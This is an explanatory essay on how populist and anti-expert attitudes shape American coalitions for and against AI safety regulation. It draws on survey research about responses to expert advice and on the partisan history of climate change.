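# Populist Anti-Expert Politics and Coalitions for AI Safety Policy

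## Populism, distrust of experts and the politics of AI safety

Populism is the view that politics is a struggle between a good people and a corrupt elite. It now shapes much of the American argument over artificial intelligence, and politicians use it both to support and to oppose regulation. Some call the companies that build AI a self-serving elite and want laws to restrain them. Others say the same of the researchers, donors and officials who want those laws, and accuse them of exaggerating the danger to gain power or to shield favored firms from competition.

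Supporters of AI safety policy, meaning rules to reduce severe harm from advanced AI, face an awkward choice of allies. Voters who are angry at elites can give them votes against the AI companies, but those voters can also turn against them. Which happens depends partly on what kind of distrust a voter feels, and political scientists distinguish several kinds.

### Populism and its neighbors

Many scholars now use the political scientist Cas Mudde's definition of populism. It describes populism as the view that society is divided into two groups, "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite", each uniform and hostile to the other, and that politics should carry out the people's general will. The University of Oslo contrasts this moral division with socialism's division by economic position. A populist may therefore support a billionaire he thinks is honest and on his side.

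Scholars call populism a "thin" ideology because it offers little beyond its quarrel with elites and has to borrow a program from nationalism, socialism or another fuller ideology. Left-wing and right-wing populists can therefore agree on who is to blame and still want different laws. In December 2025, when Donald Trump signed an order against state AI laws, his former chief strategist Steve Bannon complained that "tech bros" were turning Trump's own supporters away from him "while they line their pockets". Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* quotes the remark, in which Bannon named a culprit and a motive but didn't say what an AI law should contain.

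Anti-intellectualism is a general mistrust of experts and intellectuals, whatever the topic. People can be anti-intellectual without being populist if, for example, they doubt dentists on fluoridated water, economists on trade and physicists on nuclear power but have no particular theory about who runs the country. *Anti-Intellectualism, Populism, and Motivated Resistance to Expert Consensus* (Merkley, 2020) measured the attitude by asking Americans how much they trusted several kinds of expert. Populism can contribute to it, since populists may see experts as a class that wants power over ordinary citizens, but so can religious fundamentalism and conservative ideology. Merkley wrote in Good Authority that 20 to 25 percent of Americans distrust experts, and his experiments suggest that expert advice can backfire with this group.

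Science-related populism is a narrower term, coined by Mede and Schäfer (2020) in *Science-related populism* for the view that ordinary people, not an academic elite, should decide about science and say what is true. People who hold this view make two separate demands. The first concerns who chooses what scientists study and who pays for it. Jair Bolsonaro made this kind of demand as president of Brazil when he said that legitimate research must "generate immediate return to the taxpayer". The second concerns who decides what is true, and Mede and Schäfer's examples of it include Trump's suggestion that his "natural instinct for science" outranked the evidence.

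People who talk this way often have no objection to science as such. Mede and Schäfer describe two anti-immigration websites in Finland whose writers accepted the scientific method but thought corrupt academics were misapplying it, so they looked for better experts elsewhere. Other populists go further and rank common sense and personal experience above any study. Both groups tend to attack scientists' motives. *Anti-intellectualism amid the COVID-19 pandemic* sorted hostile tweets about Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known infectious disease specialist, by whether they set scientists against the people, attacked scientists' motives or attacked their knowledge. Attacks on motives were the most common.

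Much criticism of science is not populist. Mede and Schäfer exclude religious objections, ethical worries about biotechnology, and research that companies commission to cast doubt on findings about smoking or global warming. A tobacco company that commissions such research is not trying to give authority to ordinary people. The same test works for AI. An investor who calls the catastrophic risks of AI a fantasy may be right, wrong or protecting his money, but his argument becomes populist only if he adds that an elite invented the danger to rule over everyone else.

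Technocracy is government guided by experts and justified by their knowledge rather than by popular will. In *Will vs. Reason*, Caramani treats technocracy and populism as rival alternatives to party government, but voters mix the two more freely than the theory would suggest. Bertsou and Caramani (2020), in *People Haven’t Had Enough of Experts*, surveyed citizens in nine European democracies and found that about 12 percent fitted a technocratic profile. These people were better educated than citizens with populist attitudes, trusted politics more and avoided the ideological extremes. Both groups disliked ordinary politics, but they disagreed about whether an elite should lead.

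Surprisingly, citizens in the survey who held populist attitudes also strongly wanted more expertise in politics. The paper's title responds to Michael Gove, the British minister who claimed during the 2016 Brexit campaign that people had "had enough of experts". This evidence suggests that it is quite ordinary for a voter to think every politician is corrupt and to want a panel of independent economists to run the economy. There may be many such voters in the United States too, since LSE (2016) reported survey data in which over half of Americans rated decision-making by unelected experts as fairly or very good. Those answers predate the pandemic, so they are a weak guide to opinion now.

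A voter can despise both Congress and the AI companies and still want independent testers to examine new AI models, but only if she believes the testers are not part of the same elite.

### What AI safety policy asks for, and who first asked

AI safety policy covers testing, audits and incident reports, and stricter versions also limit AI development. Its supporters worry most about catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control.

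Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, privately circulated a 2026 draft bill in Congress that would apply to the company itself. Politico obtained the text, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the main terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine AI developers and their most advanced models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's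 controls.

Anthropic said these were sensible policies it had been advocating since June. Many safety advocates disagreed. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

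Any version of this kind of law depends on specialist judgment. Somebody has to decide whether a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen, and how soon, and voters cannot check the answer. AI safety policy is therefore partly technocratic in form, even when it passes because of popular anger.

The cause of AI safety also began among rather eccentric specialists. Justen, who discloses working for an organization that one of the cause's main funders supports, traces it to a 1990s mailing list of technological optimists called the Extropians. One member, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had wanted to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI but came to fear it, and an online community called LessWrong grew up around his writing. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving and funded largely by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, made AI risk an official area of work in 2016 and has since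 directed more than $530 million to it.

Most of the public first heard about AI safety in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, followed with a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A reader could find the company heads' signatures persuasive because the warning seemed to go against their own interests, or could ask why they kept building a technology they said might cause extinction.

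Since then the safety movement has taken up job loss, child safety and the concentration of power, and has begun to look for an audience outside its own circles. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described advocates approaching science educators and other online creators. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, and 1.6 million from one paid collaboration with a creator.

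### Which elite?

"The elite" can include political, economic, legal, cultural and intellectual elites, and Mede and Schäfer note that this vagueness lets people imagine them all as one group. In AI politics, at least four groups can fill the role: AI companies and their investors, scientists, philanthropic funders, and government officials. Anger at the companies usually favors regulation, while anger at scientists and funders usually works against it. Anger at officials can have either effect, since officials may write safety rules and may also stop the states from writing them.

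Many AI safety experts belong to more than one of these groups, and Justen gives several cases. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and helped lead it until 2024 while married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, and he joined Anthropic in January 2025. The head of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Moskovitz was a major early investor in Anthropic, with a stake now worth more than $500 million that he reportedly moved into a separate nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Paul Christiano helped devise one of the main techniques for training chatbots, wrote prolifically on LessWrong and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

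A populist opponent of regulation needs little more than these ties to present the scientist, the donor, the company and the regulator as a single clique. The biographical facts will mostly be accurate even where the conclusion is wrong. Few people understood advanced AI ten years ago and even fewer worried about it, so it is unsurprising that they met, married and hired one another, and their having done so does not prove bad faith.

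Opponents of regulation face the same problem. David Sacks, a technology investor who became Trump's AI adviser, pressed for less AI regulation. In Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies calls him a representative of Big Tech whose interests clash with those of Trump's base. Sacks argued on economic grounds, warning that a reversal on AI investment could cause a recession.

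Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters*, think AI politics is better described as populism against institutionalism than as humans against machines. Trump's movement had tied the Republican Party to populism and left the Democrats to defend established institutions. In their view, his order against state AI laws broke that pattern because it served economic elites at the expense of consumers. They are critics of the order, and its supporters would say that light regulation serves consumers well enough. Still, they have a point that voters can no longer identify the elite by party loyalty alone.

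Anthropic is the hardest case to classify. It sells AI, warns about it and lobbies for rules on it, so voters angry at AI companies and voters suspicious of safety campaigners can both be thinking of Anthropic.

### Six factions

In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) sorts the people shaping US AI policy into six factions. The Higher Ground Institute updated the guide just after the November 2026 elections. Where the guide is brief, the descriptions here also draw on Justen.

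- The tech right expects AI to bring abundance. It believes that regulation entrenches big incumbents and helps China, and it wants one federal law in place of many state ones. Its chief donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.
- The AI safety faction believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic. It wants binding rules on the leading developers now, with support from both parties, and much of its election money comes from Anthropic.
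- The AI ethics camp concentrates on harms that are already here, such as biased facial recognition and the exploitation of data workers. Timnit Gebru, who studied bias at Google until the company fired her in 2020, is a leading figure. Many in this camp resent the attention that talk of extinction receives.
- AI populists care less about what AI will become than about who controls it. They draw on teachers' unions, Democratic donors and some tech workers, and they want to make the AI industry's money toxic in politics.
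- MAGA populists come from Trump's base and distrust Big Tech. Bannon and the Georgia Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene are prominent among them, and their worries run to jobs, child safety, and family and religious values.
- Pragmatists work on the text of bills and stay out of election campaigns.

If AI populism means opposing AI companies and their owners in the name of ordinary people, it includes MAGA populists as well as the faction Gage calls AI populists. Even that left-wing faction has industry ties. An earlier edition of Gage's guide, *AI Factions*, lists an OpenAI employee as the largest single donor to one of the faction's main groups.

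That edition also has a useful glossary of what four factions understand by "safety". The AI safety faction means preventing extinction, and the ethics camp means preventing discrimination. MAGA populists take it to mean child safety, while the tech right associates it with regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the firms it is meant to control. All four could sign a petition for "AI safety" while each expecting a different law.

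This is one organization's classification, and others divide the field differently. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center identifies three schools: accelerationists, "safetyists" and skeptics. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* finds three camps among conservatives alone. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing voices with no two clear sides. It is also uncertain whom each group represents. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that a group called Humans First says it represents the MAGA base, but quotes a source familiar with the administration who insists that nobody in the group has any influence in the White House.

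### Preemption and the 60-vote threshold

Much of what these factions can achieve depends on two pieces of American procedure. The first is preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. It matters for AI because states have acted where Congress has not, as California did with SB 53, its law on advanced AI. A federal law could set a minimum standard and let states go beyond it, or it could forbid them to. It could also forbid state rules while putting little or nothing in their place. A state-law moratorium would do roughly this by banning states from making or enforcing AI laws for some years. A president has weaker tools, since an executive order cannot repeal a state's statute. In an order of December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold federal broadband money.

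The second is a Senate rule that requires 60 of 100 votes to end debate on most bills, so 41 senators can block a bill even though passing it takes only a simple majority. Neither party usually holds 60 seats, so an ordinary AI bill needs votes from both parties, whether it tightens rules or blocks state AI laws.

There are ways to make a proposal easier to pass. A procedure called reconciliation lets certain budget bills pass the Senate by simple majority, though they can cover only budget matters. A sponsor can also attach a proposal to legislation that Congress feels obliged to pass, such as the annual defense bill. Opponents of state AI laws tried both routes in 2025 and failed both times, against senators with politics as different as Bernie Sanders's and Josh Hawley's. Those senators formed a blocking coalition, which only has to agree to reject a proposal, while an enacting coalition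 has to agree on the same new rule and usually needs 60 senators.

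## How distrust of experts changes the response to expert advice

Suppose a voter named Dana hears a biologist on the radio warn that new AI models could soon help an amateur make a dangerous virus. He wants the government to test models before companies release them. Dana can't check the biology, but she can consider who he is, who pays him, and whether his reasons make sense before deciding whether to support the testing rule.

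Distrust could keep a listener from accepting an expert's advice at more than one point. She may stop listening at the word "professor". She may listen and find his reasons weak, or find them good and still suspect him of working for somebody. A pollster would record the same "no" each time, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone trying to persuade her, because a better argument might win her over only if she is still listening.

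Some people disregard expert advice before hearing it. *Anti-intellectualism and the mass public's response to the COVID-19 pandemic* includes two experiments, with about 2,500 participants, on where people look for information. The preference for expert sources was weaker among participants with higher levels of anti-intellectualism.

### Measuring hostility toward scientists

The SciPop scale is an established measure of science-related populism. According to *Populism towards science*, its developers tested 17 statements in two representative surveys and kept the eight that worked best in German, French and Italian. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (fully disagree) to 5 (fully agree). The statements form four pairs, one for each dimension of the attitude. The table paraphrases the English wording in Eberl, Huber and colleagues (2022), *Measuring Public Attitudes Toward Political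 and Science-Related Populism in Surveys*, and adds invented answers for Dana.

| Dimension | The two statements | Dana's answers | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary people are good | Trust in common sense unites them; they are honest | 5, 4 | 4.5 |
| The academic elite is bad | Scientists seek only their own advantage; they collude with politics and business | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| The people should decide about research | They should influence scientists' work; people like me should help choose the topics | 4, 4 | 4.0 |
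| The people should say what is true | Life experience beats scientists' estimates; common sense should count for more than studies | 4, 5 | 4.5 |

Mede, Schäfer and colleagues (2022), in *Who supports science-related populism?*, average each pair of answers and take the lowest of the four averages as the person's score. Dana's score is therefore 2.5, well below the 4.0 at which they count someone as endorsing all four dimensions. If they had averaged all eight answers instead, she would have scored about 3.9, just below that threshold.

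They use the lowest average because populism requires all of its components. Dana admires common sense and wants a say in research, but she doesn't think scientists are corrupt. Admiring common sense more wouldn't make her a populist, because she still wouldn't see a corrupt elite opposed to the people. Wuttke, Schimpf and Schoen (2020), in *When the Whole Is Greater than the Sum of Its Parts*, call such concepts non-compensatory, meaning that a high value on one component cannot offset a low value on another.

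How common science-related populism appears to be depends heavily on the method used to measure it. Mede and colleagues analyzed 2019 telephone interviews with 1,050 Swiss residents and found an average score of 2.22, whereas a plain average of all eight answers gave 3.02. Only 2.8 percent of respondents endorsed all four dimensions, and 55 percent rejected at least one. The Swiss answers followed roughly the same pattern as Dana's, with warmth toward ordinary people scoring highest (3.29) and hostility toward scientists lowest (2.77). Respondents with higher scores tended to know less about science but to be more interested in it.

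*Assessing the SciPop Scale across 68 Countries/Regions* seriously challenges the lowest-average rule. It examined answers from 69,341 people and found support for the four dimensions in most places. But scores built by averaging, after a statistical adjustment to make countries comparable, explained related attitudes better than scores based on the lowest dimension. One likely reason is that the lowest average discards information, since two people who both score 2.5 may differ a lot on the other three dimensions. Averaging may be better for prediction, although the rule follows the definition of populism more closely.

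A person could cross the line quickly. If news about AI researchers' ties to industry led Dana to answer 4 to both statements about the academic elite, her score would rise from 2.5 to 4.0, even though her views on common sense and research hadn't changed.

Hostility toward scientists and hostility toward politicians are separate attitudes, and they can have opposite effects on whether people want experts to make political decisions. In early 2021, Eberl and colleagues measured both attitudes in an Austrian panel, using the SciPop questionnaire for scientists and a political populism questionnaire for politicians. They also asked whether independent experts, using scientific evidence, should take important decisions in place of elected politicians. Support for this was higher among people angrier at politicians, holding hostility to scientists constant (a coefficient of +0.52 on a five-point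 scale), and lower among people more hostile to scientists, holding anger at politicians constant (−0.32). This helps explain Bertsou and Caramani's finding that many populists want more expertise in government, since voters who despise politicians may see experts as the alternative.

### Telling people that experts agree

Merkley studied how people with anti-intellectualism, the broader mistrust of experts, respond when they learn that experts agree. He used the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of a representative sample of Americans, and his own survey of about 3,600 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. In both, people who mistrusted experts tended to reject the scientific position on climate change, nuclear power, genetically modified food and water fluoridation. The link was stronger among people who followed politics closely. Party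 and ideology were less consistently related to these views, so mistrust of experts seems to be more than a by-product of partisanship.

In the experiment, Merkley told one group what experts agree on about the four subjects and told the other group nothing, then asked everyone to rate their support for the expert positions. He reports in Good Authority that among people with little anti-intellectual feeling, those who read about the consensus were on average six points more supportive on the study's scale than those who didn't. Among strong anti-intellectuals, reading about it lowered support by nine points.

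Merkley also varied what participants read beforehand. Some read an ordinary nonpolitical news story. Others read a lightly edited report of a Trump campaign rally that contained a populist quotation. One version attributed the quotation to Angus King, an independent senator from Maine. Another attributed it to Trump for Republican readers and to Bernie Sanders for Democrats and independents. After the populist article, anti-intellectualism predicted resistance to the consensus message twice as strongly. The rhetoric had this effect even when it didn't mention experts.

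The doubling means that a person's existing view of experts mattered twice as much to their response, not that twice as many people rejected the experts or that the nine-point drop became eighteen. Psychologists call this priming. The article led people to apply a mistrust they already had to the next thing they read.

Merkley didn't test AI, but the finding suggests a problem for AI campaigners. If a speaker denounces billionaires and then cites a statement by leading scientists, the denunciation may make listeners less receptive to the statement. Dana might come away angrier at the AI companies and less willing to believe the biologist.

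The experiment provides limited evidence because Mechanical Turk workers are not a representative sample, and they read a few paragraphs in one sitting. The evidence for a backlash is also weaker than the evidence for the general pattern. In his 2019 dissertation, *When experts talk, does anyone listen?*, Merkley summarized the findings more mildly, saying that anti-intellectuals are less persuaded by expert agreement, especially after anti-elite rhetoric. It seems safe to say that consensus messages work less well on anti-intellectuals, but to support the stronger claim that these messages do harm, the result would need to be repeated with other samples and subjects.

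The dissertation also suggests that ordinary news coverage resembles the populist condition more than the neutral one. Merkley analyzed more than 280,000 news stories on ten issues where experts largely agree. The stories rarely discussed the agreement, and when they did, it usually appeared among claims and counterclaims from polarizing politicians.

Politicians have a reason to keep using anti-expert rhetoric. Motta (2017), in *Republicans are increasingly antagonistic toward experts. Here's why that matters*, used more than 40 years of surveys to study whether mistrust of experts helps politicians win votes. George Wallace, the segregationist who ran for president in 1968, mocked "pointy-headed intellectuals". In a 1972 survey, about 22 percent of people with hardly any trust in the scientific community were likely to have backed him, compared with 12 percent of those with a great deal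 of trust.

Motta used interviews with the same people at several points in the 2016 campaign. Respondents said whether they would rather trust the opinions of ordinary people than those of experts and intellectuals, and Motta placed their feelings about the candidates on a scale from 0 (for Hillary Clinton) to 1 (for Trump). In July, people who strongly preferred ordinary people's opinions averaged 0.49 and those who strongly disagreed averaged 0.44. By October the averages were 0.51 and 0.43. These gaps, of 0.05 and 0.08, are modest. Motta concluded that mistrust of experts led to support for Trump and not the reverse. Repeated interviews help establish which came first, but a third influence could still have driven both.

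Distrust of experts has become more partisan over time. In 1991, 47 percent of liberals and 46 percent of conservatives expressed high trust in the scientific community. By 2014, the figures were 53 and 36 percent. In a later article for Scientific American, Motta estimated that nearly a third of Americans held anti-intellectual views at any point in the past several decades. This is higher than Merkley's estimate, which comes from different data, but on either figure most Americans are not anti-intellectual. Motta also found that Republicans became especially likely to hold these views in response to the Tea Party, the anti-government movement of the 2010s.

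### Giving people reasons

Telling people that experts agree gives them little reason to accept a claim beyond trust in the experts. People usually encounter experts when a doctor or an official recommends something and explains why. Peresman, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Populists Listen to Expertise?*, tested how more than 7,500 people in the United States, Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic responded to this kind of advice.

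They measured political populism on a scale with three parts: faith in the people, hostility to elites, and a habit of seeing politics as good against evil. They converted each part to a number between 0 and 1 and multiplied the three together. Someone with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 scores only about 0.08, so on this scale too, high scores on two parts don't make up for a low score on the third.

Before the experiment, the researchers compared the most populist quarter of their respondents with the least populist quarter. Only 4 percent of the most populist group trusted politicians and 8 percent trusted the national government, compared with 28 and 47 percent of the least populist group. But 62 percent of the most populist group trusted scientists, compared with 87 percent of the least populist. Nearly equal shares of the two groups, 30 and 32 percent, found it acceptable for governments to let scientific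 experts determine policy. Fewer of the most populist respondents approved of following expert advice without doing one's own research (17 percent, compared with 29 percent of the least populist).

Each person then read four vignettes, or short invented situations. Two concerned policy, on climate change and immigration. The other two concerned medical decisions, one about treatment for a child who identifies as transgender and one about whether to give birth at home or in a hospital. For each vignette the researchers randomly chose three things:

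- which of two opposing recommendations the person read;
- whether the argument was strong, with reasons and research behind it, or weak, with little more than a remark that this is what people usually do;
- whether an extra expert source backed the advice, and if so whether it was a government body or an independent one such as academic researchers.

Respondents rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to follow the advice or support the proposal. Acceptance was 0.44 points lower at the top of the populism scale than at the bottom. The difference remained after controlling for party and ideology, so left-right politics did not explain it, and it also remained after controlling for respondents' existing views on the subject. The link was significant on three of the four topics in the Dutch sample, one in the American sample and none in the British sample.

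A strong argument raised acceptance by 0.22 points, with about the same increase for populists as for everyone else, so the gap between them remained. The researchers had wrongly predicted that populists would care more about argument quality because they would give less weight to the source. The strong arguments were only mildly better than the weak ones, with average reasoning ratings of 3.37 and 2.99 out of 5, so a really good argument might have a larger effect.

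An extra government source had no detectable effect, and an extra independent source added only 0.05 points, again with no clear difference between populists and others.

Populists respond to arguments like everyone else, but results from Peresman and colleagues suggest that they accept less advice because they judge the same texts more harshly. They rated the arguments as worse reasoned (by 0.40 points across the populism scale) and were much more likely to see political bias (by 0.95 points). In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a relationship passes through a third factor, perceived bias accounted for about 97 percent of the link between populism and lower acceptance. Perceived quality, analyzed separately, accounted for about 77 percent.

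### Why the 97 percent does not prove a cause

A mediation analysis multiplies the relationship between populism and perceived bias, here 0.95 points, by the relationship between perceived bias and acceptance. For the product to equal 97 percent of a 0.44-point gap, each extra point of perceived bias has to go with roughly 0.45 points less acceptance (0.95 × 0.45 ≈ 0.43). The result would be the same whether perceived bias caused the rejection or merely accompanied it.

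Peresman and colleagues assigned arguments and sources at random, but they couldn't assign populism or suspicion. Respondents also judged the expert's bias and the advice after reading the same text. Someone who disliked a proposal on sight might then call the expert biased when the survey asked, and their answers would look exactly like those of someone who noticed the bias first. General cynicism could also produce both the suspicion and the refusal. The figures of 97 and 77 add up to far more than 100, so the two judgments clearly overlap and the figures aren't separate shares of the gap. Peresman and colleagues warn against reading too much into the result without better causal evidence.

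Populists saw more bias in the advice even after the researchers accounted for participants' earlier opinions on each subject, so disagreement with the advice alone doesn't explain the difference.

A direct test of the bias explanation would change the suspicion itself, for instance by convincing half the respondents that the expert has nothing to gain, and then check whether the gap narrows. The independent source was the closest the study came to this, and it hardly helped. Peresman and colleagues doubt that people really ignore sources and think a one-line mention of an unfamiliar source was too weak a treatment. They may well be right, but the result still gives the bias explanation little support.

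### General rejection or a higher standard

These experiments support two explanations of Dana's response. She may reject experts because they are experts, so that hearing more of them say the same thing only annoys her, which fits the backlash Merkley found. Or she may be willing to take expert advice but hold it to a higher standard, looking harder for bias and bad reasoning. Peresman and colleagues favor the second explanation, and their results on argument strength are good evidence for it.

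*Do Populists Really Reject Expert Judgment?* (Bergan, Lapinski and Turner, 2022) examines opinion on protections under the Clean Water Act, the main American law against water pollution. According to a summary by Peresman and colleagues, the study found that when experts agree, their cues can persuade even populists who strongly distrusted experts beforehand. This is hard to reconcile with Merkley's finding that a similar message pushed away people who distrusted experts.

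The studies may conflict partly because they measured different people. Merkley's anti-intellectuals mistrust experts by definition, while most of the populists in the five-country study trusted scientists. The messages also differed. Merkley's reported a consensus, which a demanding listener could reasonably find unconvincing, whereas those used by Peresman and colleagues gave reasons. But high standards don't easily explain why a listener would move further away from the experts, unless she took the message as a sign that someone was trying to manipulate her. Most likely, both kinds of listener exist, and the demanding kind is more common among political populists. The five-country study also had trouble recruiting people with the least education, so its results are less reliable for them.

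None of these experiments used warnings about AI, so applying their results to AI is an inference. AI differs from fluoridation in two relevant ways. AI experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 of them to find out why. Many AI experts also work for the companies they warn about.

If Dana rejects experts in general, disagreement among them should matter little to her. She would dismiss both the biologist and the engineer who says the biologist is exaggerating, and go by common sense or a politician she likes. She might even react less angrily than in Merkley's experiment, because nobody would be telling her that all the experts agree. Who pays the experts should also matter little to her, so a company scientist who warned against his employer's product would get no credit for it.

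The higher-standard reading predicts that both things matter a lot. When experts disagree, each side gives Dana reasons to doubt the other, and she would compare their arguments and look into their motives. She could still misjudge the balance of opinion. The Narwhal's *We're easily confused about what experts really think, new research shows* describes experiments in which the researcher Koehler gave people a numerical summary of economists' views. The results suggest that hearing an expert from each side can distort people's sense of how far experts agree, even when they have seen the summary.

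On this reading she would also discount a company engineer who calls AI safe, since his salary depends on it. A company engineer who calls it dangerous is harder for her to judge, because he may be speaking against his own interest or may want rules that his employer can afford and smaller rivals can't. Since perceived bias accounted for more of the gap than perceived quality did, financial ties should reduce an AI expert's credibility more with populist listeners than with others.

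PsyPost's *Liberals trust experts more than conservatives but expert labels still matter* describes research in which conservatives favored "production" experts, such as economists, over "impact" experts, such as environmental scientists. By analogy, they might prefer engineers who build AI to researchers who study its harms. But the expert's field made no consistent difference when participants judged the accuracy of particular claims.

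There is a little direct evidence that arguments about AI can change people's views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people at a Harvard discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20 percent lowered it. Few people who reject experts are likely to choose to attend such an event, so the result doesn't show which picture of Dana is right.

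## How climate change and vaccines became party issues

Before the Kyoto climate treaty of 1997, Republicans and Democrats in the United States held much the same beliefs about climate change. In Gallup polls, the gap between the shares of each party who worried about it a great deal then grew from 14 percentage points in 2000 to 49 in 2017. Merkley and his fellow political scientist Dominik Stecula cite these figures in *Unbalanced*, an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that often criticizes the environmental movement. The scientific evidence grew stronger over the same years, so weaker science can't explain why the gap widened.

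One possible reason is populism among voters. People who see a corrupt elite in government may see scientists as another. The other is party cues, the signals party leaders give supporters about which side of an issue to take. Both parties contain populists, so populism alone should produce doubters in both, and it doesn't explain why the parties separated around 2000. If cues are the reason, the parties should move apart once politicians start talking about the subject.

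### Democratic messengers and Republican doubt

In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) used nearly 200 opinion polls to measure American climate skepticism yearly from 1986 to 2014, and quarterly from 2001. They compared this measure with a computer analysis of what politicians said in climate news over the same period. They also ran a survey experiment with 3,000 Americans on Mechanical Turk.

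Around the time of the Kyoto Protocol, politicians appeared in about a quarter of climate coverage. By 2014 they appeared in more than half, and most of them were Democrats. At times more than half of all climate stories mentioned Democratic leaders, while fewer than 10 percent mentioned Republican leaders. At least 90 percent of Democratic messages supported climate science or action to limit warming. Republican messages were mixed. Under 20 percent cast doubt on the science during George W. Bush's presidency, and the share opposing either the science or climate policy did not exceed 40 percent until Barack Obama's second term.

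A Republican who followed the news therefore heard a clear message from Democrats and a muddled one from her own party. Merkley and Stecula think the Democratic message did more to shape her opinion, by repelling her. Their main example is Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, whom three-quarters of Republicans disliked. In 2007, the year after his documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out, he featured in nearly a quarter of network television reports on climate change and more than half of those on Fox News.

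In the polling data, Democratic messages tended to precede Republican skepticism. The experiment fit this pattern, since Republicans who read that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science gave more skeptical answers.

The timing is suggestive but not conclusive, because a bill to limit emissions would both put Democrats in the news and remind Republicans that they dislike new taxes and regulations. The polls can't separate these two effects, but the experiment can for people who read one short message in one sitting, and only for them.

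Many American conservatives doubt both climate change and evolution, but Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change and had no influence on their doubts about evolution. Tesler also found, in comparisons across time and between countries and in an experiment, that opinion on global warming shifted with the amount of ideological rhetoric. Political cues seem to matter most on new and technical subjects. Few people had a view on carbon dioxide before they heard one from a politician, while many had already learned what to think about evolution at church.

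### Where industry-funded doubt fits

A better-known account blames the fossil fuel industry. In *Merchants of Doubt*, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe a long campaign by companies, conservative think tanks and contrarian scientists. They say journalists helped the campaign by giving both sides equal space. The literature review *Climate Change Denial Skepticism* traces organized denial to conservative groups and the energy industry in the mid-20th century.

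Merkley and Stecula accept that the campaign existed but doubt that much of it reached the public. In the 1984 to 2014 news coverage they studied, deniers never appeared in more than 25 percent of climate articles. Industry groups appeared more often over time, but only 16 percent of their messages denied the science, mostly around the time of the Kyoto Protocol. The share of coverage that stressed scientific uncertainty fell from about 45 percent in 1997 to about 10 percent in 2014. Fox News was much more likely than other outlets to dispute the consensus, though it seldom quoted established skeptics.

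George Marshall, a climate communication specialist, replied to them in the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* that a confident performer with a good story will always persuade more people than a nervous scientist who hedges every sentence. If he is right, counting articles understates what the deniers achieved, because one good performance may persuade more people than several accurate reports.

Counting articles also misses anything lobbyists and donors told politicians in private. Merkley and Stecula acknowledge that the campaign may have had an important influence on Republican officeholders. Industry money could then have worked through party cues, with companies persuading politicians who in turn persuaded voters. This would fit the hardening of Republican rhetoric under Obama, but the news data can't show how much of that hardening the industry paid for.

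### Populist attitudes and climate skepticism

Party cues don't explain why some members of each party resist climate policy more than others. In *From Populism to Climate Scepticism*, Huber, Greussing and Eberl argue that populist attitudes affect climate opinion in two ways. One is through distrust of political institutions. Governments and parliaments carry out climate policy, so people who distrust them become more skeptical of the whole subject. The other is through distrust of climate scientists, whom populists may count among the elite. A voter who distrusts the government might accept the physics and still oppose a carbon tax because she expects the government to waste the money. More evidence about warming would do little to change her mind.

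A Dutch study, *It’s a Hoax! The Mediating Factors behind Populist Climate Policy Opposition*, tested more specific versions of these ideas on a random sample of citizens in 2019. People with stronger populist attitudes were more likely to believe that climate science is unreliable and that politicians exploit climate change for political gain, and people with these beliefs were more likely to oppose climate policy. The pattern held for both left-wing and right-wing respondents, and when the researchers accounted for trust in institutions. Like the mediation analysis by Peresman and colleagues, this study can't show whether the beliefs came before the opposition.

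European parties show a similar pattern. In a lecture reported by ECPS (2025), a research center on populism, Huber described an expert survey of 31 countries in which more populist parties were more skeptical of climate science and policy, on both the left and the right. Supporters of these parties get cues that match their own suspicions, so the two explanations are hard to separate in Europe.

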